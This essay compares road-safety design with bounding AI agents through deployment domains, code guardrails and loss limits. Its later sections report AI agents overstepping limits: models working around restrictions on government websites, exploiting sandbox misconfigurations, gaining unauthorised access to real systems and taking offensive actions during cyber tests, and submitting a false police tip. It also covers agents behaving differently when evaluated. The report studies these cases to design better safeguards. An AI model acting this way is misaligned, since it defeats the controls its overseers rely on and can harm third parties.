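### Measures that help whoever is driving

The changes in Kashiwa helped both human and automated drivers, while a junction sensor that transmits only to buses helps only the buses. The table sorts the main measures by which drivers they help. Its last column shows whether a measure still protects people when neither the driver nor any sensor has detected the danger.

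| Measure | Helps human drivers | Helps automated vehicles | Protects if nobody detects the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower speed limit | Yes, if they obey it | Yes | Yes |
| Longer sightlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear lane markings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital notices of roadworks | Yes, through navigation | Yes | No |
| Roadside sensors | Only with a sign or display | Yes | No |
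| Lane for automated vehicles | No | Yes | Only if a barrier separates it |

Longer sightlines help both human and automated drivers. If a city removes some parking spaces so that drivers can see 20 metres of clear road instead of 10, an automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time from 52 km/h instead of 33. A human who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard can stop in time from 34 km/h instead of 20. The automated car can drive faster in both cases, but the human gains almost as much speed.

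Developers told a ministry working group in Japan that roads people find easy to drive, with signs where a camera can see them, are also easy for their software, because it learns from human driving and relies on cameras. This won't hold for every system, but it makes good ordinary road design a safer investment than equipment for one type of sensor.

Barriers and lower speed limits are the only measures in the table that help everyone and still work when detection fails. An authority can justify them even if no automated vehicle ever uses the road.

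### Who pays, and who has to make room?

The first objection is cost. Aigner and colleagues report the view that authorities need figures showing the value of automation before they can discuss investing in it. In Japan, a member of the ministry's expert panel pointed out that the state cannot equip every location. Many local authorities haven't even digitised their roadworks notices, and the working group heard that the benefit doesn't yet justify the cost.

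A reasonable answer is to split the cost according to who benefits. Road safety budgets can pay for barriers, markings and sightlines, while fleet operators can pay for sensors that serve only their vehicles. Japan is preparing for a similar arrangement with standards that would let companies install such sensors on public roads.

Authorities also risk buying equipment that soon becomes useless. A roadside camera that makes up for poor software may be unnecessary in five years, but one that shows what is behind a lorry will still be useful, because better software won't let a car see through the lorry. Equipment that helps vehicles merge will also stay useful, because cars accelerate up to twice as fast as heavy vehicles, whatever software they run.

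Another objection is that cities would push pedestrians and cyclists aside to give the vehicles a clear path. Japan is developing a freight road that fully separates the two, with driverless carriers in a space closed to people. MLIT's *令和７年度実証実験の結果について* reports that in fiscal 2025 trials, machines could unload and carry goods without staff, but only under limited conditions, such as one carrier driving straight ahead. A new freight road doesn't take existing streets from pedestrians or cyclists, and motorways already exclude people on foot.

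City streets are different because people live on them. Lie and colleagues would restrict the cars there so that children can walk and cycle without any risk of injury from automated vehicles. Japan's trials include separate paths for buses and bicycles, which can protect cyclists whether or not a person drives the bus. Before putting up a fence, a city could ask whether it would build the same one if people drove all the vehicles. If not, it should slow the vehicles down, because the fence would only make walking harder so that buses can go faster.

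### When outside data is wrong or late

Two faults in Japan lend some support to Lie and colleagues' doubt about external sensors. In Shimotsuke, the mounting of a roadside camera sank by a few millimetres, which moved part of the scene out of view. Staff noticed before the trial and corrected it in about six hours. The fault in Shijonawate was more dangerous. A roadside sensor detected an oncoming car, but a programming error turned this into a signal that the junction was clear. Staff on board, whom a driverless vehicle would not have, had to intervene several times. The correction took about 19 days.

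A vehicle's own sensors can catch such an error only if they can see the same area, but outside data is most useful where they can't. If the vehicle's sensors miss 5% of oncoming cars and the roadside sensor independently misses 1%, together they miss one car in 2,000. If a lorry blocks their view, the vehicle's sensors miss every car behind it, so the pair misses one in 100 of those cars.

One remedy is to let outside data make the vehicle more cautious but never less. A roadside warning could stop a bus from turning, but a "clear" signal could not override the bus's own sensors or its rules for a blocked view. This would keep much of the benefit in the right-turn trials, where the largest gain was in situations where the bus should have slowed down. However, a bus with a blocked view would still have to creep forward or wait.

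The same rule applies to old or imprecise data. Notices on the Shin-Tomei Expressway located hazards to the nearest 100 metres, and those about debris and broken-down vehicles didn't specify the lane. A lorry can use such a notice to slow down, but not to choose a lane. Missing data is harder to handle. According to Vreeswijk and colleagues, a vehicle cannot safely operate if it can't find out a condition it needs to know, so a failed weather station could halt a whole fleet. Often, instead of stopping, the vehicle would only need to slow to a speed at which it can rely on its own sensors.

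It is also unclear who is responsible for errors in the data. The project's presentation treats the reliability of the data, and liability for it, as the key question. C-Roads, a European programme for connected vehicles, offers road operators' advice on where automation is suitable but states that this advice does not guarantee safe operation. Manufacturers therefore have to design for wrong data even when the source is official.

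Operators will still want to use the data to drive faster, since that is much of its value. A regulator could allow this up to a speed at which most people would survive being hit. Suppose a bus passes a blind corner at 10 km/h on its own sensors and may go faster when a roadside sensor reports that the way is clear. If the report is wrong, the bus may hit a pedestrian without braking, so the pooled curve would support a limit of about 30 km/h. But the curve comes mostly from collisions with cars, and a flat-fronted bus may be more dangerous, which is a reason to set the limit lower.

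## What would an operational design domain for an AI agent contain?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools to complete tasks. It might look up an order, pay a refund or change a patient's record. An agent's counterpart to an operational design domain (ODD) is its deployment domain, the tasks, tools, data and conditions within which it may act. Researchers have proposed several ways to apply the ODD to AI systems, and Europe's aviation regulator has adopted the term, but none of these efforts has produced a list of conditions for agents as precise as those for cars.

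### Proposals so far

An early proposal came from Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. A general-purpose language model has so many possible uses that, in Khlaaf's view, nobody can assess its risks as a whole. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no procedure for vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants AI assessors to do the same and carry out a separate assessment for each intended use, based on an ODD with five categories:

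- **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and people who check its output.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data, a sensor or an interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, race, disability and so on.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or equipment.

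Assessors go through the combinations, list the hazards and rate each by severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on data that leaves out some groups mistakes cancer for something harmless on non-white skin. The severity rating is an advantage over the road taxonomies, which lack one. But Khlaaf leaves others to estimate likelihood and sets no thresholds. A category such as "human health" helps an assessor look for hazards, but software can't use it to decide whether to accept a request.

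Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May, come closer to a limit that works while the agent is running. They propose three checks:

1. Before the agent observes anything, software compares its plan with the user's instructions and the organisation's rules.
2. Once the agent has information about its surroundings, software decides whether they lie inside the ODD.
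3. While the agent acts, software monitors each action and corrects or stops it if necessary.

Their ODD is a certified set of states of the world, described by physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context (such as the time of day), authorisation and social norms. Within it, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a medical procedure, so a check blocks that visit. A dim corridor stays inside the domain as long as the robot keeps to a speed limit.

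If each of the three checks works 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related. But Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for language-model agents. The same instruction can produce different plans, and a new model requires new estimates. They also don't say what the ODD of an agent without a body would contain. Their third check is clearly useful when a robot hands someone a glass of water, but less so when an agent edits a database.

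Among regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the idea most explicitly. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where this domain ends and what the system should not be used for. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

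Developers still have to work out how to write such a domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes the ODD central to certification but gives no further guidance on defining one. The paper proposes a table format. An earlier paper, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), bases its format on the road standard ISO 34503. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* proposes using ODDs to help show that high-risk systems comply with the EU's AI Act.

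Singapore's guidance is the most practical for agents, although it is written in terms of limits and permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and systems, its autonomy and the area it can affect. It recommends limits that software enforces over instructions that a model may not follow. Each organisation sets its own numerical limits.

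### From roads to tasks

The table matches the main attributes of a car's ODD with those of an agent's ODD. The last column applies the agent attributes to a refund agent at an imaginary shop.

| Car | AI agent | The refund agent's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Systems and data | One refund tool, which looks up orders itself |
| Road type | Task | Refunds for orders from the last 30 days |
| Speed | Rate and size of actions | 50 refunds a day, up to $100 each |
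| Weather | Unusual inputs | Messages in English with an order number and no attachments |
| Other road users | Other agents and people affected | Requests only from the customer who placed the order |
| Minimal risk condition | Safe way of stopping | Finish or cancel the current refund, then pass open cases to staff |

Area is the easiest attribute to apply to AI agents. Access controls keep an agent inside certain systems, much as a geofence keeps a car inside part of the map. IMDA distinguishes agents confined to an isolated test environment from those that can reach internal or external systems. It also distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. An agent that can operate a whole computer and browser can do nearly anything a person could do with them, which makes its area very hard to describe.

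An agent's task and tools determine which mistakes it can make, much as the type of road largely determines which collisions are possible. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

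A car's speed has two counterparts in an AI agent, the number of actions it takes in a given time and the size of each action. A car moving at speed v travels a distance of v·t in the time t before its driver reacts. A faulty agent's losses before anyone intervenes are the number of wrong actions per day, times the loss from each, times the number of days. IMDA warns that agents can act so quickly that oversight catches an error only after the harm is done. Limiting the rate of actions gives people time to react.

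Unusual inputs are the hardest part to specify. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines an aircraft system's domain by the data the system may encounter instead of by scenarios. This suits an agent, whose surroundings consist mostly of data. But Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a written domain depends on what people understand about variation and expected limitations. A message that looks ordinary to a person may still confuse a language model.

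Engineers can measure rain in millimetres per hour, but Bensalem and colleagues know of no adequate measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. The refund agent's domain therefore restricts properties that software can check, such as whether a message has an attachment. These restrictions exclude some difficult inputs, but they don't exclude a confusing paragraph in plain English.

Other agents, like other traffic, can make a sensible action harmful. In an example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, but a second agent blocks the larger ones to protect revenue, so a customer is promised a refund that the company doesn't pay. Bensalem and colleagues cover only single agents, and suggest that a system with several would need a check that traces every instruction back to a verified human. The domain also has to cover people who never deal with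 the agent, such as another customer whose record it might expose.

Finally, an agent needs a safe way to stop. If the refund agent stops after sending the money but before recording the payment, an employee may pay the customer again. The tool should therefore complete both steps or neither. Staff also need a list of unfinished cases, and a plan for taking the agent offline should include enough people to handle them.

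Some limits are hard to write down because they exist only in people's heads. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit constraints, such as laws and company policies, from implicit ones that belong to professional judgement. An experienced clerk may know that a third claim in a month deserves a closer look, even if no policy mentions it. Unless someone asks the clerk, the agent's domain will omit that rule.

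### Rules in the prompt and rules in the tool

The best evidence on enforcing such limits comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of symbolic guardrails. These are ordinary program code that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer.

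In a review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, 61% gave the agent no safety or security rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five had general rules that someone could verify from the agent's actions. All five were for agents in a particular field, which supports the case for a narrow domain, since the rules for changing flights are much easier to list than the rules for using a computer.

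Next, they sorted the rules for three agents by whether code could enforce them. Code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Overall, that is 93 rules, or 74%. Most of these needed only a simple check of a tool call, a fixed format or confirmation by the user. Five needed more elaborate methods, for instance to control the order in which the agent uses its tools.

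Finally, they ran the agents with and without the guardrails. Both versions had the full rules in their prompt, the text that instructs the model.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Runs that broke a rule without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
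| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The first column of percentages counts only rules that code can enforce. With guardrails, no run broke these rules, because the code rejected every action that would have. The agents also completed more tasks, although chance could explain the improvement for the airline agents. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why the tool rejected an action can try a permitted one.

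Narrower tools reduced rule-breaking on their own. The original medical agent had two generic tools for sending requests to the database, and it broke a rule in 39% of runs. With eight specific tools and no guardrails, it did so in 23%. In a separate set of 50 tasks in which simulated users tried to get the agent to break rules, narrower tools cut the rate from 78% to 62%. That is still far too high for an agent that can order medication, so it needs the checks as well.

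A rule that exists only in the prompt, like the advice in Tesla's manual, depends on the model to follow it, while a check in the tool is more like the hard limit in Super Cruise. The stronger model broke far fewer rules than the weaker one, and newer models may do even better, but a company has little reason to accept even a 1% failure rate for a rule that a line of code can enforce.

The figure of zero excludes the quarter of rules that code could not enforce, such as keeping a neutral tone or inventing no facts. For some of these, a company can use a second model as a judge, which will make mistakes too, or it can rewrite the rule so that code can enforce it. For example, an airline that doesn't want its agent to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asks could block the payment tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But the tool would then stay blocked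 for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

Code can also check the wrong information. In the airline example, the agent supplies the customer's ID, and the tool compares it with the owner of the ticket. If the agent has mixed up two customers, it may supply the wrong person's ID and pass the check. The tool could avoid relying on the agent for the ID by taking it from the customer's login.

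The study was also small and partly artificial. Language models played the users, and another model wrote most of the rules for the medical agent with help from an automated hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues tested only 23 of that agent's 34 enforceable rules, mainly because they lacked the medical knowledge to test the others. The results are good evidence that simple checks are practical for narrow agents, but they don't show how often such agents cause harm in real companies.

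### How much the refund agent can lose

The refund agent may use one tool, pay refunds only on recent orders, pay at most $100 a time and make at most 50 payments a day. The most it can wrongly pay out is:

largest loss = amount per refund × refunds per day × days until discovery

This comes to $100 × 50 = $5,000 a day, or $10,000 if the shop takes two days to notice. The limit holds whether the agent misread a policy, believed a false story or received a faulty update, as long as the tool enforces the limit and the agent has no other way to pay. That may be harder to ensure with a very capable agent.

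The expected loss is much smaller. If the agent normally pays 30 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 2% of them are wrong, it loses $24 a day. The worst day costs about 200 times as much, and the shop can calculate that worst-day loss before it has any evidence about how often the agent fails.

The limits do different jobs:

| Limit | Main effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | Cuts exposure | Rules out mistakes with prices, stock or customer records |
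| Recent orders only | Cuts exposure | Keeps out old disputes, which are harder to judge |
| $100 a refund | Limits harm | Makes each wrong payment smaller |
| 50 refunds a day | Limits harm | Stops a repeated mistake from growing |

The daily limit would count as exposure in Nilsson's equation, because it restricts how much the agent does. It changes nothing on a normal day with 30 refunds, but it matters when something has gone wrong, much as a limit on fleet size matters when every car has the same fault. The $100 limit also cuts exposure a little, because larger claims go to staff, though staff may make mistakes too.

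The limits on harm still work when a restriction on exposure fails. If the tool reads the wrong date and accepts a two-year-old order, the agent will handle a dispute that the shop meant to keep away from it, but it still can't pay more than $100 on that order or $5,000 that day.

IMDA makes a similar distinction in its list of risk factors. Autonomy and task complexity affect how likely an error is, while reversibility and access to sensitive data affect how much harm it does. IMDA lists access to external systems as affecting both, since an agent that reads the open web may encounter malicious text and one that sends data out may leak it. Removing that access therefore reduces both the likelihood of an error and the harm it does.

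The daily limit matters more for software than for a clerk. An agent that pays one refund every two seconds could make 43,200 payments in a day, worth $4.3 million at $100 each. The limit also has to cover all copies of the agent together. If the shop runs 20 copies and each has its own limit of 50 refunds, the largest daily loss is $100,000. If the count resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay 50 refunds just before and 50 just after, so it is better to apply the limit to any 24-hour period.

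Finding problems sooner lowers the largest possible loss without turning away any customers. Dayos reviews a sample of its agent's routine actions every two weeks, which is reasonable for password resets because staff can undo them. For the refund agent, a two-week delay would allow a loss of $70,000. The daily limit can serve as an alarm. If refunds arrive at random and average 30 a day, the agent would reach 50 by chance about once in five years, so staff should investigate the same day. An agent that makes its usual 30 payments but pays $100 each time would not trigger this alarm, though it would pay out $3,000 instead of the usual $1,200, so the shop should also set an alert on the daily total.

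None of these limits protects a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. The agent could turn away 500 people in a day without making any payments and still be inside its domain. The shop could let the agent approve refunds but send every refusal to a person. If there are too many refusals for staff to review, the shop could instead limit how many claims the agent may refuse each day.

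## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

The refund agent is an easy case because its worst mistakes cost the shop money, and one tool limits how much. There is no such simple measure of harm for an agent that handles medical records or browses the web. Such an agent may also respond to a limit by trying another way to complete its task, which a car at the edge of its map does not do.

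### The search for a counterpart to kinetic energy

Road designers can work from a single harmful quantity, kinetic energy, and from roughly known limits on how much of it a human body can withstand. For AI agents, the candidates for a similar quantity are the money at risk, the number of people affected, whether staff can undo an action, and the rate of action.

For AI agents, a limit on money is the closest equivalent to a speed limit. Money has a unit and can be totalled across days and across copies of an agent. But a shop can absorb a $5,000 loss that would ruin some of its customers, so no single sum corresponds to 30 km/h. Many harmful actions also involve no spending, such as sending a patient's record to the wrong company.

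For leaked data, the number of people affected is a better measure. If an agent can open only the record of the patient it is dealing with, one wrong message exposes one person. If it can export a table of 10,000 patients, the same mistake exposes all of them. However, the count is the same whether the leak reveals a postal address or a psychiatric diagnosis. The harm also continues after the mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that an organisation cannot take data back from another organisation or control what the recipient's agent does with it.

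One of the listed controls keeps the data away from the agent. The agent works with placeholders instead of names and dates of birth, and separate software fills in the values each recipient is allowed to have. In Haddon's terms, this avoids creating the hazard, because the agent never has the real values and so can't leak them.

It is useful to ask whether staff can undo an action, but the answer depends on when they try and what other people have done by then. A buyer can usually cancel an order only until the supplier ships it. Undoing an action may also leave its effects in place. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointments, restoring them from a backup doesn't help a patient whom the clinic has already turned away.

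Software has an advantage over roads here, because a deal between agents can be held for review before it takes effect and a collision can't. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which a deal is not yet final. If deals take 48 hours to clear and staff review them every 24 hours, staff see each mistaken deal in time to cancel it.

Limiting how often an agent acts slows the build-up of harm, but a single action can publish a database. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts and on the total resources it uses, but they concede that the thresholds are difficult to choose. Agents have no equivalent of the injury curves that relate a vehicle's speed to the risk of injury and can be used to set speed limits.

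None of the four measures makes harmful advice less dangerous. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 questions about medicines a day, and one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. The agent moves no money, each wrong answer affects one person, and a correction may arrive after that person has taken the medicine. Limiting the agent to 100 questions a day would reduce the dangerous answers from one a day to one every 100 days, but each would be just as dangerous. Bad advice is more like a wrong road sign than a collision, because the harm depends on what the reader does next. The operator can stop the agent from answering questions about doses, or have a pharmacist check the answers.

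The four measures can reveal little about how much harm an action could do, as one real case shows. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in one form about one case, at no cost, and the police could delete it. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, yet it would have scored just as low on money and rate of action.

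Companies therefore need separate limits on, for example, payments, access to records and messages to outsiders. This is compatible with Haddon's strategies, which apply to toxic fumes as well as moving cars, but it makes the risks of different agents much harder to compare. A road authority can say that 30 km/h is safer for pedestrians than 50 km/h, while a company has no common scale for comparing an agent that may spend $5,000 a day with one that may read 50 medical records.

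### Agents that try another route

A car's geofence is a fixed part of its route planning, so the software considers only roads inside the boundary. Even the Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes were not trying to get past a restriction to finish the trip.

An AI agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. If a tool blocks an action, the agent treats that as another result and may try something different. This is helpful if the agent finds a permitted way to do its task, but it is a problem if the next attempt achieves what the restriction was there to prevent.

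Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such cases. Most are forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

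A boundary has to be more reliable when an agent can keep trying to get past it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent may stop after the first refusal. But a gap that one copy finds is open to every other copy. A more capable model may also find gaps that its predecessor missed, whereas the impact a human body can tolerate doesn't change with the next software release.

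In this respect an agent is more like a human driver than an automated car. People also speed where they expect no police, and Vision Zero's third rule obliges designers to respond by changing the road. A cable barrier works whatever the driver intended. The equivalent for an agent is a limit it cannot change, such as a payment system that rejects the 51st refund. Removing the web connection is another such limit, much like California's freeway ban, but tests without live websites provide less evidence about how an agent behaves on them.

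Such limits also need a different kind of test from geofences, which testers can reasonably check by driving a car up to the edge of its map many times. Repeating ordinary tasks would be a poor test of an agent's boundary. Reid and colleagues recommend that testers take the role of the agent's model and try to break out of its restrictions.

Incidents during tests may exaggerate how often agents overstep limits in normal use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six models did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

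That finding makes bad results less alarming and good ones less reassuring, because a score partly depends on how the model interprets the test. Some of the cases in Anthropic's report also come from the company's internal use of Claude rather than from tests.

### General-purpose models have no declared domain

A manufacturer declares a car's operational design domain (ODD) before it goes into service. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept, "intended purpose". This is the use a provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The purpose largely determines whether the strictest rules apply. For example, a program for filtering job applications counts as high-risk, while one for sorting holiday photos does not.

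The concept fits general-purpose models poorly because companies sell the same model for writing, programming, research and much else. The Act requires the model's provider to document the tasks it intends the model to perform, but an accurate list for a leading model would include most office work and so exclude very little.

The Act therefore leaves much of the job to whoever puts the model to a particular use. Once the high-risk rules apply, a business that turns a general-purpose system into a filter for job applications will take on a provider's duties. It makes sense for the business to define the domain, because it knows its own applicants and procedures. But it usually knows much less than the developer about how the model fails, whereas a car manufacturer that writes an ODD also knows the sensors.

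Usage policies, the terms that developers attach to their models, fill only part of the gap. They mostly list forbidden uses, such as building weapons or writing malware. Customers may do anything the list omits, which in ASAM's vocabulary is a permissive default. A ban on malware is aimed at customers with bad intentions, while an ODD describes where the system works, so a shop could comply with the whole policy and still give a model work that it does badly. Some policies come closer to an ODD by requiring a professional to be involved in legal or medical advice.

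Many companies with a reputation to protect set a domain for their agents even where no law requires it. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026: agents for employees, whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow task and strict limits.

Consumers are less likely than companies to check an agent's limits before using it. OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, lets people create agents that check in to flights, deal with customer service and manage personal accounts. A company's risk department might ask what such an agent may do and who will notice its mistakes, but a consumer can switch it on without considering either question.

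### Agents from different organisations

An automated car shares the road with strangers, but the same traffic law applies to all of them, and the car can measure their position and speed. An AI agent may have to deal with another agent whose owner, instructions and abilities it can't verify. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules the agents have in common. In the simplest, one organisation runs every agent. In a federated system, such as an online marketplace, several organisations accept shared rules. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents.

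An organisation can restrict its own agents in all three situations, but its restrictions cover less of what can go wrong. In one of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a company allows a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the seller belongs to another organisation, the company can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

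Other failures can occur even if every agent obeys its limits. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents may each spend $100, and one seller cuts its price slightly. If all the agents switch to that seller within a minute, it receives $1 million in orders. If it then raises its price, they may all move to the next seller, and the cycle can repeat. Reid and colleagues compare such feedback to the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share values temporarily fell by about $1 trillion, partly because of automated trading.

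They suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. A fixed delay would give sellers time to react, although the orders would still arrive together. Random delays of up to an hour would spread the 10,000 orders out to about 170 a minute. The marketplace would have to impose them, because a single buyer gains nothing by waiting.

Agents can also draw one another out of their domains. A counterparty might ask an agent to continue a negotiation on a channel that the agent's owner doesn't control, under conditions nobody planned for. Fog can take a car out of its domain too, but a counterparty can also adapt to the agent's defences. Reid and colleagues advise companies to let agents connect only to approved services, and to treat links and addresses from a counterparty as information rather than instructions.

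Failures are also harder to investigate. Police can inspect both vehicles after a collision, but when a failure involves two companies' agents, each company has only its own logs, and investigators can't reliably combine them unless the companies agreed on shared identities and records in advance. On the open internet, no widely trusted body issues identities for agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile.

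### Is it still worth bounding agents?

Bounding an agent is useful even if the boundary is imperfect and there is no single measure of harm, because each tool the agent lacks rules out some mistakes and removes a possible way around the other limits. There is some evidence that technical boundaries hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox, an isolated test environment, to reach outside systems. Models did exploit errors in how staff had configured the sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside.

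The best reply is that this covers only the models tested, the evaluations run inside that sandbox, and what the monitors could detect. A more capable model might succeed where these failed, and the boundary may not be where people think it is. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

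This is also the main evidence that bounding gives false assurance. People run riskier tests in an environment they believe is closed, so a boundary that doesn't actually hold can be worse than none. The models' own judgement was a poor substitute for the missing boundary. Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks, but in the October cases milder workarounds also occurred in other kinds of work.

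Even so, the July failure better supports checking boundaries than abandoning them. A network test before each evaluation could have revealed the open connection. Anthropic has since added software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is close to a minimal risk condition, and the software provides a second safeguard if the boundary is misconfigured. It can still miss an attempt, so the tests should also use accounts and data that would allow little damage if a model got out.

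The other objection is that restrictions make an agent less useful. Reid and colleagues accept that an agent with a narrow scope is less flexible and far less general than the assistants many people want. A personal assistant that can only book trains, for example, would be little help with most tasks. Restrictions can also shift work elsewhere, as they do with robotaxi trips. An employee whose company agent refuses a task may give it to a personal agent that has no limits.

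Restrictions may make an agent with a narrow job only slightly less useful, or even more useful, since Hong and colleagues' agents completed more tasks with guardrails than without. For broad jobs, a company can allow many tasks and limit the consequences of each, much as a low speed cap lets a shuttle mix with pedestrians. For example, an assistant might draft any email but send none until its user approves. This protects against badly worded messages as well as leaks, provided the user reads the drafts properly. At half a minute each, checking 200 drafts a day takes an hour and forty minutes. Nobody can check 20,000 a day that way, so an agent working at that volume also needs a narrower set of tasks.
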